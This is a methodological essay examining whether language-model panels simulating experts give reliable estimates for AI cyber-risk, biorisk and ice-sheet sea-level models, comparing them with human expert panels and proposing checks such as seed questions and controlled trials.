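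Ranges can also change the estimated severity when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose average is

(a + 4m + b)/6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest possible ones. Suppose the most likely damage is $1 million, with limits of $0.2 million and $20 million. The average is $4.0 million. If an estimator narrows the limits to $0.5 million and $2 million, the average falls to $1.1 million. Something like this happened in other scenarios for which only the simulated panel gave estimates. In two of them, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, giving attackers current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetric than those in the starting data, and partly to the panel's view that AI tools could get in the attackers' way.

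### The replication with two other models

Lorenz and Fritz asked panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to estimate the same ten quantities, this time in two rounds. The table shows the final medians for the highest level of AI ability. The last row is the product of the two medians, which gives a rough number of attacks.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
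| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The Opus panel's figures imply 13 times as many attacks as the human experts' and 19 times as many as the GPT-5.1 panel's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than people, while Opus 4.1, from the same developer, gave much higher ones. The procedures differed, but it is hard to conclude from these results that language models in general underestimate risk.

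The written reasons hint at how the two panels differed, though they don't explain the size of the gap. The GPT-5.1 panel compared an AI system that solves the whole benchmark to a "near-senior automated exploit assistant", while the Opus panel expected a "democratisation of technical aspects".

The choice of average also affects how close a model appears to human experts. In the first round, the experts' mean estimate for the number of groups was 52, and GPT-5.1's was 27, about half as many. The final medians were almost the same.

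### One ransom question with two readings

For the size of the ransom, much of the disagreement came from the ambiguous briefing described earlier. The human experts started from the average payment by victims who pay, $550,000. Four of the five members of each model panel started from the average over all successful attacks, $165,000, because only 30% of victims pay. The reworded question asked explicitly for the first amount. These are the first-round medians:

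| Panel and wording | Lowest AI ability | Highest AI ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, original | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| GPT-5.1, original | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| Opus 4.1, original | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| GPT-5.1, reworded | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1, reworded | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose an analyst treated the human medians as the correct answers and calculated F, the typical factor of error, over all five levels of ability. With the original wording, F is 3.0 for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, so Opus looks clearly better. With the new wording, F is 1.06 for GPT-5.1 and 1.18 for Opus, so GPT-5.1 looks better. Opus looked better with the original wording because it started from a low figure and raised it steeply, so the two differences from the human estimates partly cancelled out.

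Rewording therefore nearly closed the gap for GPT-5.1, whose medians were within 10% of the human ones at every level. It revealed a different disagreement for Opus, whose panel started close to the human figure but was a third above it at the highest level, because its forecasts had AI raising ransoms more.

The human experts could just as easily have looked unskilled. If the question had been scored against a recorded average over all successful attacks, the experts' starting figure would have been more than three times too high. The model panelists who began at $165,000 would have seemed to know more about ransomware, when they had only read the question differently.

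The first-round answers in the GPT-5.1 panel suggested that the panelists had read the question differently. Four estimates for the lowest level were between $171,000 and $180,000, and the fifth was $560,000. The low estimates were about 30% of the high one, which matches the payment rate in the briefing. The panelist who gave the high estimate kept it in the second round and suggested that the others had combined the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. An analyst can look for such clusters, and can also ask every expert and model for the ransom without AI before asking for any estimates. The briefing contains that answer, so anyone who replies $165,000 when the analyst means $550,000 has read the question differently from the analyst.

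## Whether success on known answers carries over to unobservable quantities

An analyst who tests a language model on predicting benchmark scores usually wants to use it to estimate something unobservable, such as the chance that a criminal group's malware works. Trusting that estimate requires assuming that the model is accurate on questions with known answers and that those questions resemble the unobservable one. If both assumptions hold, the estimate deserves about as much trust as the model's other answers. The model's small errors on hidden benchmark scores support the assumption about accuracy, but they cannot show that the questions are alike.

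### What the questions have to share

Two questions about the same subject can require different skills. A hidden Cybench score and the malware question both concern AI and computer security. But the panels that estimated the score could see the results of 19 other agents on the same test, and they seem to have placed the missing agent among them. Nobody has such data on how often criminal groups' attacks succeed with different AI systems. The briefing for the malware question gave one comparable figure, the 25% chance without AI, and that was itself an estimate. Forecasts of the ice sheets have a similar problem, because nobody has measured how ice sheets respond to several degrees of warming over three centuries.

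Accuracy does not always carry over even from one benchmark to another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people's forecasts with the results on several benchmarks. The median forecast was about right for tests of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, and fairly close for two others. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, it was 20 points too low, and checking the forecasts on the other four tests would have given no warning of this. Epoch AI attributes the error partly to some forecasters failing to extend the existing trend, and partly to many expecting companies to be reluctant to report progress on a cybersecurity test, a mistake that even a forecaster who judged AI's abilities perfectly could make.

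A model can also match experts by a method that fails elsewhere. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., 2025) compared six language models' ratings of news outlets with those of experts. The models often matched the experts, but the results suggest that they relied more on word associations and statistical patterns than on reasoning about context. Such patterns may work well for outlets that people have written about for years but poorly for a kind of attack that nobody has described yet.

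### Tests that disqualify but do not prove

Lorenz and Fritz accept that no test can prove a model right about an unobservable quantity. They instead propose two tests that any reliable estimator must pass. First, it must be accurate and calibrated on similar quantities that can be measured. Second, relevant information must move its estimate in the right direction, and removing that information must move the estimate back towards an uninformed guess.

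The less likely an unreliable model is to pass the benchmark test, the more a pass should raise an analyst's confidence. Suppose the analyst initially gives a model a 50% chance of being reliable on the malware question, and expects a reliable model to pass the test 95% of the time.

| Chance that an unreliable model passes | Chance the model is reliable if it passes | Chance the model is reliable if it fails |
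|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

If a model can pass by interpolating between visible scores, the top row is closer to the truth, and a pass is only weak evidence that the model is reliable. A failure is more informative than a pass in both rows, as Lorenz and Fritz's position implies. But this assumes that reliable models almost always pass. If a model could be good at judging criminals but mediocre at guessing benchmark scores, so that only 60% of reliable models passed, a failure in the bottom row would still leave a 33% chance that the model was reliable. Such a failure would justify caution about the model but would hardly be enough to rule it out.

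The analyst also has to decide what counts as passing. The panels' central estimates were accurate, but their ranges often missed the true score. Lorenz and Fritz do not count this as a failure, but an analyst whose risk model uses ranges as inputs might well do so.

Analysts can test sensitivity to evidence even on the unobservable quantity itself. Nobody knows how often the malware would work, but a more skilled attacker should succeed at least as often as a less skilled one, so analysts know the direction of the change but not its size. But the test is easy to pass. A model would pass with estimates of 10, 20 and 30% for three increasing levels of skill, or with estimates of 30, 60 and 90%.

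### The same doubt about human experts

Cooke's method relies on the same inference when it gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The evidence that such weights help comes from other seed questions, so it doesn't show whether the skill carries over to quantities nobody can measure.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity answered both questions with known answers and questions about unobservable quantities. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Observation will not soon show which figure is closer to the truth. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take almost 250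 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

The experts also predicted when language models would gain these abilities, and that prediction could be checked. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, they did not expect this before 2030, but further research indicated that models already had some of the abilities.

Failure on known answers, like success, may not carry over to a different kind of question. A rule that disqualified anyone who failed would exclude these experts, but the 1.5% estimate assumes that the abilities exist, so it does not depend on when they arrive. A biologist may know a great deal about how pathogens spread and little about how fast AI improves. The error in timing matters much more to someone who wants the risk for a particular year.

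Expertise may carry over to unobservable quantities better in people than in language models. Someone who has analysed real malware has seen attempts fail and knows why, and in *SciPredict* the experts were much better than the models at recognizing which outcomes they could predict. These reasons are plausible, but testing them on an unobservable quantity would require knowing its true value.

SaferAI, the organization behind the malware study, tested a human reviewer without using known answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues report that its researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities from a risk model, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert argued that all three were wrong. This is modest evidence that the expert's knowledge applied to the quantities in the model, because only one reviewer was tested and the unaltered figures could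 also have been wrong. Analysts could easily give a language model the same test.

### SaferAI's four checks

SaferAI also checked whether simulated experts could supply the numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues summarize the results from *LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation*, a technical report by Quarks, Tlaie Boria and colleagues (2025). In the procedure they describe, a language model plays five cybersecurity experts, such as a specialist who attacks large companies' systems with their permission. Each simulated expert analyses what an AI system could do if it could solve a given benchmark task, and then estimates the attacker's chance of success. The researchers average the five estimates.

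| Check | What is known | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the fastest human team's time on each Cybench task | the time | estimates reflected differences in difficulty |
| Estimate the attacker's success with increasingly able AI | the direction | success rose with AI ability |
| Change the attacker's skill or the target's defences | the direction | estimates changed coherently |
| Compare the trend with two groups of human experts | nothing | close to one of the groups |

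Predicting solve times is a useful seed question. The malware question describes an AI system by the hardest task it can solve, so anyone who misjudges the tasks will also misjudge the system. But the solve times in Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, so a rough sense of difficulty is enough to produce a correlation. The benchmark has been public since August 2024, so the model may have seen the times. The times also depend on how many teams competed, because the fastest team in a larger field will tend to be quicker. The tasks come from four competitions, one with 4,493 teams and another with 831.

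The check that estimates rise as AI becomes more capable is weaker, because the simulated experts in SaferAI's procedure use each task's solve time as a guide to its difficulty. They could pass simply by giving higher estimates for longer times. Passing on one step of an attack also did not guarantee consistent results for a whole risk model. In the later ransomware study, the simulated panel's estimate of total risk sometimes fell as the AI system became more capable.

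SaferAI also tested whether the simulated experts contradicted themselves. For AI systems with published scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, the researchers made one set of estimates from each benchmark, and the two sets never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. Murray, Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is internally consistent. However, 3.6 points is not small compared with the 5 to 10 points by which human experts thought the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also warn that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Here, the same simulated experts produced both sets, so if they underrate AI's usefulness to criminals, both sets will be too low.

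### Two human panels and two model panels

The comparison with human experts is difficult to interpret because the experts disagreed. For the malware study, Murray and colleagues split their experts into two panels, placing people from the same organization in different panels and including public and private employers in each. Both panels received the same material and followed the same steps. Even so, according to Lorenz and Fritz, the panels' average estimates for the five levels of AI ability differed by 16.6 percentage points, with Panel B consistently below Panel A.

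When Lorenz and Fritz gave the question to their simulated experts, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Panel A's by 5.0 points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, with Opus generally higher. GPT-5.1 was thus closer to Panel A than Panel B was. Given the gap between the panels, GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from Panel B's by at least 11.6 points on average.

The next table shows what each panel's average error would be if the true probabilities equalled Panel A's estimates, Panel B's, or the midpoint between them. It assumes that, at every level, Opus's estimates were higher than Panel A's and Panel B's were lower than Panel A's.

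| True probabilities | Panel A | Panel B | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A's estimates | 0 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Midpoint | 8.3 | 8.3 | 3.3 to 13.3 | 21.1 |
| Panel B's estimates | 16.6 | 0 | 11.6 to 21.6 | 29.4 |

GPT-5.1 could therefore be more accurate than either human panel or less accurate than both. Its closeness to Panel A is good evidence of its accuracy only if there is a separate reason to think Panel A was right, and the study had no seed questions that could provide one.

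A model can also match a panel more easily when there are two. If the panels estimate 40% and 57%, any answer from 35 to 45% or from 52 to 62% is within 5 points of one of them, which is twice the range a single panel would allow. A model is more likely to agree with some human experts by chance when the experts disagree more with each other.

The disagreement may be partly due to chance. Only seven experts answered every question, so each group was small. If individual experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages of two independent groups of four would typically differ by about 11 points. Discussion can widen the gap by drawing each group towards its most persuasive member. A third and fourth group would show how much human estimates vary, though not which are correct.

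All four panels gave higher estimates as the AI system's hardest task became more difficult. This is only somewhat reassuring, because anyone who knew the 25% starting point and the order of the tasks could have done the same. The models differed most from the human experts over an AI system whose hardest task was "Unbreakable", in which the solver must get a program to run forbidden Python code. The models put the attacker's chance of success at 51 to 61%, while the human experts put it at 30 to 39%. The fastest human team took about two hours, but the experts thought this time overstated the task's technical difficulty. If the experts were right, the models may have overestimated the AI system's ability.

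An analyst could use known answers to investigate that disagreement. If "Unbreakable" is easier than its solve time suggests, AI agents that fail other two-hour tasks should often solve it. The result would show which side understood the evidence better, though it would not give the malware's chance of success.

When the estimates can't be checked, the analyst can run the risk model with each panel's figures. If the same safeguard is worth buying at both 45% and 62%, the decision doesn't depend on which figure is right. Lohn (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts who have little evidence don't have to limit themselves to asking experts for probabilities.

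### Ice sheets and sea level

The sea-level study allows a comparison in a field with a long record of measurements. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 specialists about the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The experts considered two warming paths, one rising from 1.5 to 2°C and then holding steady, and the other rising from 2 to 5°C. They gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how much snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea would differ from 2000–2010 levels in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

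Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with five simulated specialists, including a glacier researcher and a computer modeller. They compared the results with repeated samples of five from the 14 experts with usable answers. For 2050 on the high-warming path, the human median was 120 millimetres of sea-level rise, while both models' medians were about 65.

For 2300 on the same path, GPT-5.1's median was 1,178 millimetres, still about half the human experts' figure. Opus 4.1 had closed the gap with the experts, with a median of roughly 3,060 millimetres, 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. At least one of the two models must therefore be wrong by a factor of 1.6 or more. The models had agreed closely on 2050, so an analyst looking at those forecasts would have had no warning of this error.

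Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the models follow the human medians at near dates and diverge from them at distant ones. Under high warming, this is true only of the absolute gap. GPT-5.1's and the experts' estimates of sea-level rise from the ice sheets differed by 55 millimetres for 2050 and by over 1,000 for 2300, but GPT-5.1's estimate was about half the experts' for both years, a difference that would already matter to a coastal planner using the 2050 estimate.

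Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on seed questions with known answers. For 2050, the weighted median was close to the unweighted one, so the human figure does not seem to come from the worst-calibrated experts. Lorenz and Fritz weighted the simulated experts equally and report no seed questions for them, so the simulated panel lacks this check. Increasing the GPT-5.1 panel from 5 to 14 simulated experts hardly changed its estimates.

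Contamination is possible because the original study came out years before the models' training data end. A model could have memorized what the experts said about 2300 and agreed with them without any judgment of its own, even though, as Lorenz and Fritz point out, nobody could have memorized the sea level itself. Close agreement in this replication is therefore weaker evidence than in the malware study, which appeared after both models' training cutoffs. The large gap for 2050 at least shows that the models did not simply repeat the published answer.

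Nobody yet knows who is right about 2050, and the measurements that Lorenz and Fritz added to the briefing are little help. Greenland added only 0.1 millimetres to sea level beyond its 2000–2010 trend from 2018 to 2023, and West and East Antarctica added 0.1 and 0.2 millimetres respectively beyond theirs from 2018 to 2020. Each figure is smaller than its margin of uncertainty. Reaching either 65 or 120 millimetres would require the losses to accelerate greatly, and a few early years of data are not enough to tell how much they will accelerate.

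The GPT-5.1 panel cut its median for 2300 by 237 millimetres in response to these same small figures. A lower estimate is a reasonable response to slower losses than expected, so the panel passes the sensitivity test. The correct size of the cut is as uncertain as the original estimate, and could be 20 millimetres or 500.

### Checking one step against a controlled trial

Researchers can sometimes measure something close to a single step of a risk model. For the malware step, they could recruit people with the skills of a typical criminal group, give a random half of them an AI system, and count how many in each half build working malware on an isolated network. They would collect predictions from experts and models beforehand. Murray, Barrett and colleagues hope to register predictions for trials of this kind, which they expect to be the least noisy check available, but they have not yet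 done so. In biology, the wet-lab trial has already tested human forecasters this way, and most of them greatly overestimated the novices' success.

The larger the effect, the smaller the trial needs to be. If AI raised the success rate from 25% to 35%, researchers would need about 330 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it raised the rate to 60%, they would need only about 31. Trials are therefore most practical for the most capable AI systems. The estimates in the malware study also varied most for these systems. Such systems already exist, since Claude Opus 4.6 has solved 93% of Cybench.

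A trial still measures something slightly different from the real step. Volunteers have a deadline, while criminals can try for months, and an isolated network has no security team watching it. The malware question also covers only groups that have already broken into the company. These groups are probably more skilled than average, so a trial with average participants could underestimate their success. But a trial is much closer to the real step than a benchmark score is, which makes the argument from resemblance more convincing.

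Measuring one component of a risk estimate may do little to reduce the uncertainty in the total. Suppose a risk model multiplies six independent quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 2. The total is then uncertain by a factor of about 5.5, and measuring one quantity exactly reduces this to 4.7. If one quantity is instead uncertain by a factor of 5, the total is uncertain by a factor of 9.3, and measuring that quantity exactly reduces this to 4.7. Researchers should therefore start with the most uncertain component. In the ransomware study, however, the model panels disagreed most about the number of criminal groups, which no laboratory trial can measure.

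Security companies' records may help with such counts. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each group will carry out many more ransomware attacks that also threaten to publish stolen data. Murray, Barrett and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track attackers to notice. The absence of an increase would be strong evidence against the model, but the cause of any increase would be hard to establish because AI systems and criminals' behaviour are changing at the same time.

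Accurate estimates of a risk model's components can still produce a wrong total if the components depend on one another. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers acknowledges that SaferAI's risk models treat all their components as independent, although criminals may attack more often once they learn that an attack is profitable. If half of all years had 100 attacks costing $100,000 each and the other half had 300 attacks costing $300,000 each, the average annual loss would be $50 million. Multiplying the average number of attacks per year (200) by the average of the two costs per attack ($200,000) would give $40 million, even though both averages are correct.
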